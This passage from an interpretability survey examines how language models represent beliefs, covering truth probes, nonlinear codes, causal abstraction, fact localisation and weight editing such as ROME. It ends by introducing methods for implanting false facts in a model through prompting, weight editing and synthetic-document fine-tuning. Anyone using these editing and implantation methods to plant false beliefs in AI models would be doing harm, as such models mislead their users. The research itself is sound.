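At the last token, the model thus represents which objects have come up and what is in the relevant box, but it has no complete record of where everything is. The global probes choose among eight options and the local probes between two, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable. The global probes do better than chance, but they should have scored much higher than 30 per cent if the model kept a consistent list of the boxes' contents in linear form at that token.

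Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model updates a box's contents step by step across layers. Probes decoded the box's earlier and final contents best at about the same depth, whereas step-by-step updating should have made the earlier contents easiest to decode in earlier layers. The model seems to gather all the relevant information at once, after it has read which box is being queried.

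When an object is removed, the model marks the object's token within that instruction. Erasing the mark with a probe's direction made the model list the object again. The mark seems to make the object less likely as an answer for every box, not just for the one it was taken from. This normally does no harm, because each object is in only one place. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause mistakes in texts where the box matters, and measured how often the object wrongly disappeared from the answer:

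| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, but the text removes it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the first | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark at the best layer brought the object back in 59 to 74 per cent of failures of the first two kinds. A model can therefore answer questions about a changing situation correctly without having an internal record that resembles the situation. The same may be true of beliefs, in which case a method that assumes a stored list of propositions might fail on a model that works out each one when needed, from pieces that are only roughly right.

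### Reading only the last token

Most of the truth probes discussed so far read the model's activations at the last token of a statement. This may work for a short statement such as "Paris is in France", whose truth the model has probably computed by the full stop. But the last token of a longer text doesn't necessarily encode all the information the model could output.

Suppose a diplomat moves to Peru on the first page of a story, and the next several pages describe a dinner party. A probe for "the diplomat lives in Peru" might find nothing at the last token. If the experimenter then added "The diplomat lives in", the answer might appear at the new last token within a few layers. The probe would have found nothing because the information was still in the activations at "diplomat" and "Peru", along with the tags that link them, not because the model lacked the belief or encoded it nonlinearly.

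Averaging the activations over all the tokens doesn't solve the problem. In Feng and Steinhardt's scheme, the sum for "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru." is

Alice + n₁ + Laos + c₁ + Bob + n₂ + Peru + c₂

Adding up one vector per word gives the same sum for "Alice lives in Peru and Bob in Laos" as for "Alice lives in Laos and Bob in Peru", because both sentences contain the same eight words. Averaging the vectors across tokens loses the same information, so an experimenter who wants to find out who deceives whom has to keep the tokens separate and compare them.

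Contrast pairs avoid part of this difficulty because they contain a question. In the prompt "Does the diplomat live in Peru? Yes", the question specifies what the model should look up. The result may well reach the last token, but the signal from the word "Yes" is also present there.

### Facts from the prompt and facts from training

All these experiments used facts supplied in the prompt. Feng and colleagues' world has only four kinds of concept, each with 14 to 60 values, combined at random. Their similarity score didn't clearly separate the second person from the third when a prompt involved three people. The prompts also give no reason to doubt what they say about Greg or Laura, so the experiments can't show whether the model represents a proposition it accepts differently from one it merely reads. When Feng and Steinhardt say that a model "believes" a context, they mean only that its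 answers agree with the context.

Beliefs learned in training may not use binding tags. A tag links two tokens in a text, but a model can name the capital of Thailand when the prompt doesn't mention Bangkok, so the link between the two must come from the weights. Feng and Steinhardt's test about Alice and Bob depended on both kinds of link, because the passage named only countries and the answer had to be a city. Swapping the tags changed which country the model assigned to Bob, but the model still treated Bangkok as the capital of Thailand.

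## Evidence for and against nonlinear codes

Checking whether two binding tags match takes multiplication, so a linear probe can't do it even when its input includes both tags. If a model marked propositions as true in a similar way, a search for truth directions would miss its beliefs. Researchers have found several codes in neural networks that are more complicated than a single direction, though linear probes can still read some of them.

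### Five kinds of code

| Kind of code | What carries the information | What a linear probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | How far the activation extends along one vector | The value |
| Flat subspace | How far it extends along several vectors | Each value, with a separate probe |
| Curved surface | Its position on a curve or a bent sheet | Some sets of values, such as neighbours on a circle |
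| Vector length | How long the activation, or one part of it, is | Often the direction but not the length |
| Product | Whether two features agree | Each feature, but not whether they agree |

The two directions that Bürger and colleagues found for truth and negation form a flat subspace, so reading them takes no nonlinear probe.

The best-known curved code is a circle. Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. Suppose Monday lies at (1, 0) and the other days follow at equal steps around a circle of radius 1. No single direction puts the days in order, because the order wraps around from Sunday to Monday. But the probe (1, 0) scores 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, and less on the rest, so a cut-off of 0.8 identifies Monday. A linear probe can pick out any run of neighbouring days, such as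 the weekend, but not a scattered set such as Monday and Thursday.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a code based on vector length, which Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector gives the symbol, and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's position. In an invented example, A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and each is multiplied by 1, 0.1 or 0.01 for the first, second or third position. The sequence A B A is then the sum (1, 0) + (0, 0.1) + (0.01, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

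A probe for whether the third symbol is A would have to separate the values of the first number that mean yes from those that mean no. In increasing order, the values alternate: 0 means no, 0.01 yes, 0.1 no, 0.11 yes, and so on up to 1.11. No single cut-off can separate them, and the second number doesn't help because it is always 1.11 minus the first. A decoder has to remove the larger amounts before the smaller ones, and Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations.

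None of this work is about beliefs. Days and months are concepts, and the onion codes represent list positions in networks that weren't trained on language. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation serves as a causal variable. They consider the features found by Engels and colleagues to be linear but multi-dimensional. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, cite much of the same work as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. The two papers disagree partly about whether a circle in a plane should count as linear.

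### The exclusive-or case

Whether a sentence is true can depend on the product of two simpler features. For a sentence about which country a city is in, let m be +1 if it names the right country and −1 if it names the wrong one, and let p be +1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not". The sentence is true when mp = +1.

| Sentence | m | p | m·p | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | Yes |
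| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 | −1 | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | −1 | −1 | +1 | Yes |

This pattern is an exclusive-or, because a sentence is false when it either names the wrong country or contains "not", but doesn't do both. Suppose the activation contains only m and p. The two true sentences average to (0, 0), and so do the two false ones. A linear probe therefore gives true and false sentences the same average score, and it can classify at most three of the four correctly. The difference between the two means is zero, so a contrastive method would find no direction. A quadratic probe can also use products of the activations, so it can calculate m·p and classify all four correctly.

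A network can easily turn this into a linear code. Many networks contain neurons that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one of these neurons receives m + p, it outputs 2 for "Paris is in France" and 0 for the other sentences. A second neuron that receives −m − p outputs 2 only for "Paris is not in Japan". The sum of their outputs is 2 for true sentences and 0 for false ones, and a linear probe on a later layer can read it.

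*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports measurements from Qwen2.5-1.5B that fit this account. If the activations contained only m and p, the true-minus-false difference for negated sentences would be exactly opposite to the one for affirmative sentences (a cosine of −1), and the two would cancel when added. The measured cosine was −0.415, and the sum of the two differences separated true from false negated sentences with an AUROC of 0.954. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences alone scored 0.079 on the negated ones. So this small model had already combined the match with the "not" and stored the result along a direction.

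### How the Othello network came to look linear

An instructive case of apparent nonlinearity comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games, each written as a list of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules, but only 0.01 per cent of the moves it predicted were illegal. They then trained probes to tell from its activations whether each tile was black, white or empty.

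Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, which was not much better than the 27 to 29 per cent error they had on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer cut the error to 1.7 per cent, but on the random network they were barely more accurate than linear probes. Li and colleagues concluded that the network had a nonlinear representation of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, slightly above the 98.7 per cent for nonlinear probes of colour. Adding the new directions to the activations also controlled the network's predictions. After an edit, the predictions contained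 an average of 0.10 errors about which moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

The colour of a tile is the exclusive-or of its owner and whose turn it is. Let o be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The tile is black when o·s is +1. If a network stores o and s as directions, a nonlinear probe can read colour easily but a linear probe cannot read it. The accuracy figures are consistent with this. About 53 per cent of the tiles in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent of the time. The best linear probes for colour scored 79.6 per cent in the first study and 75.0 per cent in the second.

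The nonlinearity therefore came from the researchers' choice of variable. "True" could be a similarly poor choice for a language model. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma an argument between two speakers, its factuality signal shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. If a model stored "the current speaker accepts this" as a direction, the truth of a claim in such an argument would be a product of that feature and the speaker's identity. A linear probe for truth would fail, and an experimenter might wrongly infer that the model encodes its beliefs nonlinearly.

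Finding the right variable required considering the game from the perspective of the player whose turn it is, which the failure of the first probes did not suggest. That variable also did not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's own output step to each layer to find where the full set of legal moves first appeared. Late in a game, this was often an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the complete board, so the network may sometimes choose moves without first computing the whole board.

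### Counting the dimensions of truth

Three recent studies ask how many dimensions a language model uses for truth. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for sets of directions that each control whether Qwen and Gemma models accept simple statements. A truth cone consists of every vector

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₖvₖ, with each λᵢ at least 0 and not all of them 0

where the vᵢ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Training chose the vectors to do three things. Adding one to the activations for a false statement should make the model answer "Yes", removing one from the activations for a true statement should make it answer "No", and neither should affect its replies to unrelated instructions.

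Yu and colleagues then removed 64 random directions from each cone and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. In Qwen2.5-7B, every answer changed for cones of one to five dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, the share fell from 100 per cent with two dimensions to 27 per cent with five. They conclude that larger models have cones of at least five dimensions that control truthful behaviour.

But the models could answer only "Yes" or "No", so the cones may control the answer signal rather than truth. A cone can also form around a single direction, so its number of dimensions is not a count of separate truth signals. Suppose only one direction, g, affects the answer, and five perpendicular unit vectors each have a dot product of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with g. Every unit vector in their cone then has a dot product of at least 1/√5 with g, so adding any of them pushes the model the same way. Removal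 is a harder test, because removing one of the five vectors takes away only a fifth of the component along g. However, if all activations have a large component along that vector, removing it also acts as a constant push.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly using correct and incorrect answers to the questions in TruthfulQA. They projected the activations onto the directions that vary most closely with the labels and gradually increased the number of directions. Detection was best with two to eight directions and worsened with more. In GPT-2, for example, AUROC fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32.

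Despite the title, the boundary between correct and incorrect answers was flat. Methods that can draw curved boundaries came within 0.02 AUROC of a linear probe across nine models. So did the simplest possible rule, which calls an answer correct if its activation x is closer to the mean for correct answers, μ_c, than to the mean for incorrect ones, μ_i. This rule is itself a linear probe, because

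‖x − μ_c‖² < ‖x − μ_i‖² exactly when 2(μ_c − μ_i)·x > ‖μ_c‖² − ‖μ_i‖²

The score depends only on how far x extends along μ_c − μ_i. The count of two to eight dimensions therefore describes how much of the activation helps find a good direction from a limited number of labels. It doesn't show that the model keeps two to eight different truth values. Cho and colleagues leave open what the individual dimensions represent.

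The comparison with curved boundaries is some of the most direct evidence against a nonlinear code for correctness in general. It is weaker evidence about single beliefs, because the classifiers were tested on questions they had not seen. A code specific to one proposition, linear or nonlinear, could not have improved the score on questions about other propositions.

Vicidomini's preprint, by an independent researcher, suggests that the number of dimensions depends on what a model knows. The method takes pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and finds the dominant direction among the differences in activations. A full linear probe trained on the same activations provides the comparison. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

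| Pairs of sentences | Dominant direction | Full linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs about common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs, many about obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from that set and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model could complete only 32 per cent of a sample of facts from the second set. The dominant direction captures clearly less on this set, but so does the full probe, and the gap between them is only 0.011 larger than on the first set. Because the first set has only 45 pairs, such a small increase is weak evidence that truth takes up more dimensions for facts the model has learned less well. Mixing two kinds of material had a much larger effect.

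The gap shows how far the most prominent difference is from the most useful one. It doesn't really measure dimensions, since a full linear probe also reads a single direction. The gap also depends on which token is read. Vicidomini normally read the activation at the full stop after the sentence, but when the sentence ended without one, the average gap across six models shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. The last token was then the word that made the sentence true or false, so the difference partly reflected the identity of that word.

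Vicidomini also tested and retracted an earlier idea that falsehoods rotate the activation. The angle in a plane did separate true statements from false ones, but it would do so even if they differed only in sign, because reversing a vector changes its angle by 180 degrees.

### Beliefs as probability distributions

Another group of studies uses "belief state" in a technical sense, for a probability distribution over hidden causes. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols can calculate how probable each hidden state is. If η is the row of probabilities before symbol x appears, and the matrix T(x) gives the probabilities of producing x while moving from each state to each other one, the new belief state is

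η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x))

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested whether six language models carry out something like this calculation, using sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. At the best layer, linear probes on the activations explained 83 to 99 per cent of the variance in the correct belief state, depending on the model and the process. Replacing the relevant part of the activations with an unrelated belief state made the models' predictions much worse, while inserting the correct one kept them about as good as normal.

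A belief state over three hidden states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it lies in a flat triangle. If the activation contains η₁a₁ + η₂a₂ + η₃a₃, where each η is a probability and each a is a direction, a linear probe can read each probability, even though no single direction captures all three. Updating the belief is nonlinear because it requires division, but the model can still store the result linearly.

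Some of this information could be just a forecast of the next letter. In one of the four families of processes, the belief state and the forecast are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could distinguish them. In the other families, the activations contained more information about the belief state than the forecast explains.

Activations form curves when the model has to infer a quantity. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, whose mean and spread the model had to infer. As the mean went from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curved path. Linear classifiers could still identify the mean among nine options with 87 to 99 per cent accuracy, depending on the layer. But a classifier trained to distinguish two neighbouring means worked less well on pairs further along the path.

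The bend also affected steering. Sarfati and colleagues pushed the activations in a straight line, halfway from the mean for 300 to the mean for 700. The model predicted numbers centred near 500 but far too spread out. When they followed the bent path instead, the spread stayed much closer to normal. A straight push towards a belief can therefore have side effects even when the starting point and the target are both right.

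The representation of a quantity can follow a curved path even when the probabilities of its possible values are encoded linearly. Suppose the three corners of a triangle represent certainty that the mean is low, medium or high. An observer who becomes sure of each in turn follows two sides of the triangle. The path bends at the middle corner, but a linear probe can read all three probabilities at every point along it. As with Othello, whether the code looks linear depends on which variable the researcher tries to read.

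These results make it plausible that a model could represent a degree of belief in a proposition linearly, but they don't show that it does so for a claim such as "Paris is in France". In both studies, the model inferred hidden causes from thousands of symbols or a long list of numbers, and the researchers knew which probabilities or quantities to look for.

### What a stronger probe can learn by itself

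A more powerful probe can detect a nonlinear code, but it may also fit the training labels when the model doesn't represent them. An activation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million pairwise products, including squares, and a quadratic probe has a weight for each. Even a linear probe can normally fit any labels for up to 4,097 statements.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced the kind of check that Bortoletto and colleagues used on their probes for characters' beliefs. The method gives every word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on it. The network can't have encoded these labels, so any success must come from the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the resulting measure as

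selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a linear probe scores 90 per cent on truth and 55 per cent on the control, its selectivity is 35 points. A nonlinear probe that scores 95 and 90 is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones at similar accuracy. On a harder grammatical task, nonlinear probes were more accurate, and redesigning them to be more selective reduced their accuracy only slightly.

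To test a belief probe, an experimenter could give each proposition a random label and use the same label for all its paraphrases. If a probe trained on some paraphrases predicts the random labels of the other paraphrases, it can recognise the propositions. It could therefore score well on the real labels without detecting from the activations whether the model judges the propositions true.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word the same label everywhere, when a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best way to solve the control is simply to memorise each word's label, so it is a doubtful comparison for a task that depends on context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels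 to someone who already has the activations.

A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states would help a model solve a task when copied into another run. States from early in the chain of thought helped more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and label. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B, so position alone did not explain their success.

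Even a convincing control doesn't show what format a model uses. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes did well on the trained Othello network and badly on the random one, so they were reading information learned in training. But the network stored that information linearly, which became clear when pieces were labelled as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white.

### When any network fits any algorithm

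Interventions may reveal whether a probe has merely memorised labels, because such a probe should not be able to control the model. Causal abstraction uses interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher learns an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses the activations as new variables, and matches one of these to a variable in the algorithm. The researcher then swaps the new variable's value between two inputs and converts the result back into activations. If the network's output changes as the algorithm's would, the match counts as a success.

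Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that this test is empty if the map can be any reversible function. Their theorem says that any algorithm can be aligned with any network under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough structure to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
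- The network solves the task.

The second condition lets a sufficiently complicated map recover the whole input from the activations. The third lets it map to an activation that makes the network produce the algorithm's output. The map then computes the answer, and the network only passes it on. A researcher could therefore appear to find a variable for the belief that Paris is in France, even if the network has no such belief.

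In experiments, the conclusion held even when the last condition was not met. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a model completes sentences about one of two named people giving something to the other. They could perfectly align language models that had random weights with an algorithm for this task, and could also align two small trained models that had never learned it. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in a fully trained model, and during training their alignment improved roughly as the model's performance on the task did.

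Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem proves only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The learned map worked on new sentences containing the same names as the training sentences, but failed when the names were different. A test therefore needs inputs that differ from the training data in relevant ways. For a belief about Paris, that would mean new wordings and new questions about what the belief implies.

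Geiger and colleagues accept that the choice of permitted maps is crucial and argue that it should depend on the explanation's purpose, particularly prediction and generalisation. They also require that a representation can be wrong. For example, if an internal variable takes the value "same" for two different objects and this leads the network to a wrong answer, the variable helps to explain the mistake. A map that only reproduces the network's outputs can't explain it.

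*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers can find features that a model doesn't use even if they allow only linear maps, which the theorem doesn't cover. For example, a model might have one neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man (−2) or a woman (+2) but has no effect on anything, and a separate direction that controls whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1). "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (+2, −1). Both continue with "is" because the second value is −1.

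Suppose we replace only the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 in the man's sentence with its value from the woman's sentence. The activation moves by (2, 2), from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the verb becomes "are". The model then appears to use gender to choose between "is" and "are", although it never does so on ordinary text. The researchers found such features in real language models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

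A direction for a single belief could arise in the same way. An experimenter might train a direction so that swapping the model's activation along it between true and false sentences about Paris flips the model's answer. That direction may combine a signal that only detects the word "France" with one that makes the model say "Yes". The experimenter could test this by splitting the direction into the part that differs between the sentences and the part that changes the answer, then removing the first part while the model processes ordinary prompts to see whether its answers change. In the verb example, removing the gender neuron has no effect.

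## Beliefs stored across the weights

A model's dispositional beliefs, such as the belief that Paris is in France, persist across prompts because the weights store them. Researchers have asked whether each belief occupies its own part of the weights or all beliefs share the same weights.

### Why a stored belief has no activation

A weight matrix W turns an input vector k into an output vector Wk, so there is no Wk to probe until a prompt produces k. A model writing about penguins still has the weights that would produce "Paris" if it were asked where the Eiffel Tower is, but it may have no activation that represents the tower.

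When an experimenter finds a direction for a belief, it is a direction in the activations that the weights produced on particular prompts. If it recurs on many prompts, the weights presumably have a stable tendency to produce it, but this doesn't reveal how they store the belief. Steering doesn't reveal this either, because it changes the activations in a single run and leaves the weights unchanged.

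### Sixteen propositions in one network

Philosophers debated this kind of storage long before language models existed. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some neural networks have no beliefs in the everyday sense. On the everyday view, beliefs are separate states with their own contents and effects. For example, someone can forget that the car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. Or suppose a butler says he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. On the everyday view, it makes sense to ask which of the two beliefs led him to that conclusion.

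Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight inputs encoded the animal and eight encoded the property, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

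Such a network has 73 adjustable numbers: 64 weights into the hidden units, four weights from the hidden units to the output, and five biases. "Dogs have fur" turns on eight inputs, so 41 of the 73 numbers affect the answer. "Dogs have paws" shares six of those inputs and therefore 33 of the 41 numbers, so neither proposition is stored in its own separate group of weights.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The differences between the two networks were "many and widespread", and none of them alone represented the new belief, which would have been easy to find in a memory that stored each proposition separately. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition contributed to a particular answer. They also argued that networks that store "Dogs have fur" share no feature that the theory of such networks could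 describe. If human memory works like this, they argued, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives them.

### Replies to the argument

The comparison of weights is weaker evidence than it seems. Renumbering the four hidden units of Network A, along with their connections, gives 24 arrangements of the weights that compute exactly the same answers. Two networks can therefore differ in many weights but be identical at a more useful level of description. Training from different random starting weights can also produce widespread differences, even when the networks are trained on the same propositions.

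A related reply is that everyday talk about beliefs doesn't commit anyone to a particular architecture of the mind (Bogdan 2015). *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary view of medium-sized objects, but this doesn't imply that there are no tables or chairs. Similarly, if no part of the weights corresponded to a single belief, it would not follow that there are no beliefs.

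Other critics looked for the separate states in the activations. "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern over the four hidden units, even though it shares its weights with other propositions. Ramsey and colleagues replied that beliefs last for years, but a pattern disappears as soon as the input changes, and that a network has only one pattern at a time. They also argued against treating a belief as a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because the dispositions for different propositions can't act separately.

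This reply is weaker for language models, because they keep activations for many tokens at once. A model reasoning about the butler might retrieve the fact about the hotel at one token and the fact about the train at another. The two beliefs could therefore have separate effects on that occasion, even if the same weights stored both. An experimenter could test this by removing each retrieved fact in turn and seeing whether the conclusion changed.

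The weights might also contain separable beliefs in a form that is hard to see. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule this out, and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument. A simple memory shows how it could happen. Let the Eiffel Tower have the input vector, or key, (1, 1) and the Colosseum (1, −1). Let the output vector, or value, for Paris be (3, 1) and for Rome (1, 3). The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (2, −1) stores both locations, since multiplying it by either key gives the right value. It is the sum of two parts:

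| Fact | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| The Colosseum is in Rome | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Both facts | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |

Each of the four weights helps store the locations of both the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, but subtracting the first part from the weights erases only the Eiffel Tower's location. Someone who saw the weights could not tell how to divide them into these parts without knowing the keys.

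### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed that language models store facts in much this way. They first looked for the activations that matter when a model recalls a fact, using a method called causal tracing. Their own example was the Space Needle in Seattle, but the steps are the same for the Eiffel Tower:

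1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save all the activations.
2. Run it again, adding random noise to the initial vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that "Paris" becomes less probable.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at a chosen token and layer, and let the model continue.

The effect of the restored activation is

P("Paris" with noise and the restored activation) − P("Paris" with noise alone)

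Across 1,000 factual statements, noise reduced the probability that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) assigned to the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, the feed-forward networks, which process each position separately, had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

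Meng and colleagues inferred that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers then copies the information to the position where the model has to answer. Tracing measures only activations, so it shows where the information appears during a run. To test whether the weights at that point store the fact, the researchers had to change those weights.

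### Rewriting one fact

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one matrix in one feed-forward network. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, it first computes a key k\* for the tower by averaging the network's inner activations at the end of "Eiffel Tower" over 50 short, random preceding texts. Next, it searches for an output vector v\* that makes "Rome" likely after "The Eiffel Tower is in" but changes the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" as little as possible. Finally, it replaces the matrix W with

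W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia. The formula ensures that W′k\* = v\* while changing the values for other keys as little as possible. The update is rank one, meaning that it is a column vector multiplied by a row vector. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this form can reveal which layer someone has edited.

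In the two-fact memory, C is twice the identity matrix, and the new value for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 3), the value for Rome. The update has rows (−1, −1) and (1, 1), so the new matrix has rows (1, 0) and (3, 0). All four weights change, but the Colosseum's key still gives (1, 3). This works perfectly only because the two keys are perpendicular. A real layer stores far more facts, so their keys cannot all be perpendicular.

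Meng and colleagues tested ROME on thousands of invented facts. An edit succeeded if the new answer became more probable than the old one, both in the original sentence and in paraphrases. For similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris, the old answer should have remained more probable. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL behaved as intended:

| Method | Edited sentence | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
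|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on both paraphrases and similar subjects. But its edits were weaker in paraphrases, where the new answer was 62.7 percentage points more probable than the old one, compared with 97.9 points in the edited sentence.

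The edits also worked in only one direction. According to Meng and colleagues, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This is probably because a prompt such as "The iconic landmark in Paris is the" doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so it doesn't produce the key that retrieves the edited value. ROME therefore changes an association from a subject to an answer, which is less than giving the model a belief that the tower is in Rome.

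### Where tracing points and where editing works

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could complete correctly. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at several layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

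At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Editing within layers 4 to 9 still changed many facts that tracing had placed outside those layers.

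Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or making it more probable. There, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation, 58.5 per cent on average across the conditions, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

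They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit shows that the edited layer can determine the answer, but not that it stored the original fact.

The layer where tracing locates a fact can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, using three wordings. Tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". This suggests that either the fact has no single storage layer or tracing does not reliably find it.

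*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing worked over a much wider range of layers. Tracing can therefore predict where editing works, but researchers have to check this for each model.

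### Three ways to implant a belief

A model's completing a sentence with "Rome" is only weak evidence that it accepts what follows from the claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and compared three methods.

The first was prompting. The researchers had another model write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, a more recent method of editing weights directly, which they applied to each claim in a longer description of a world where the fact was true. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

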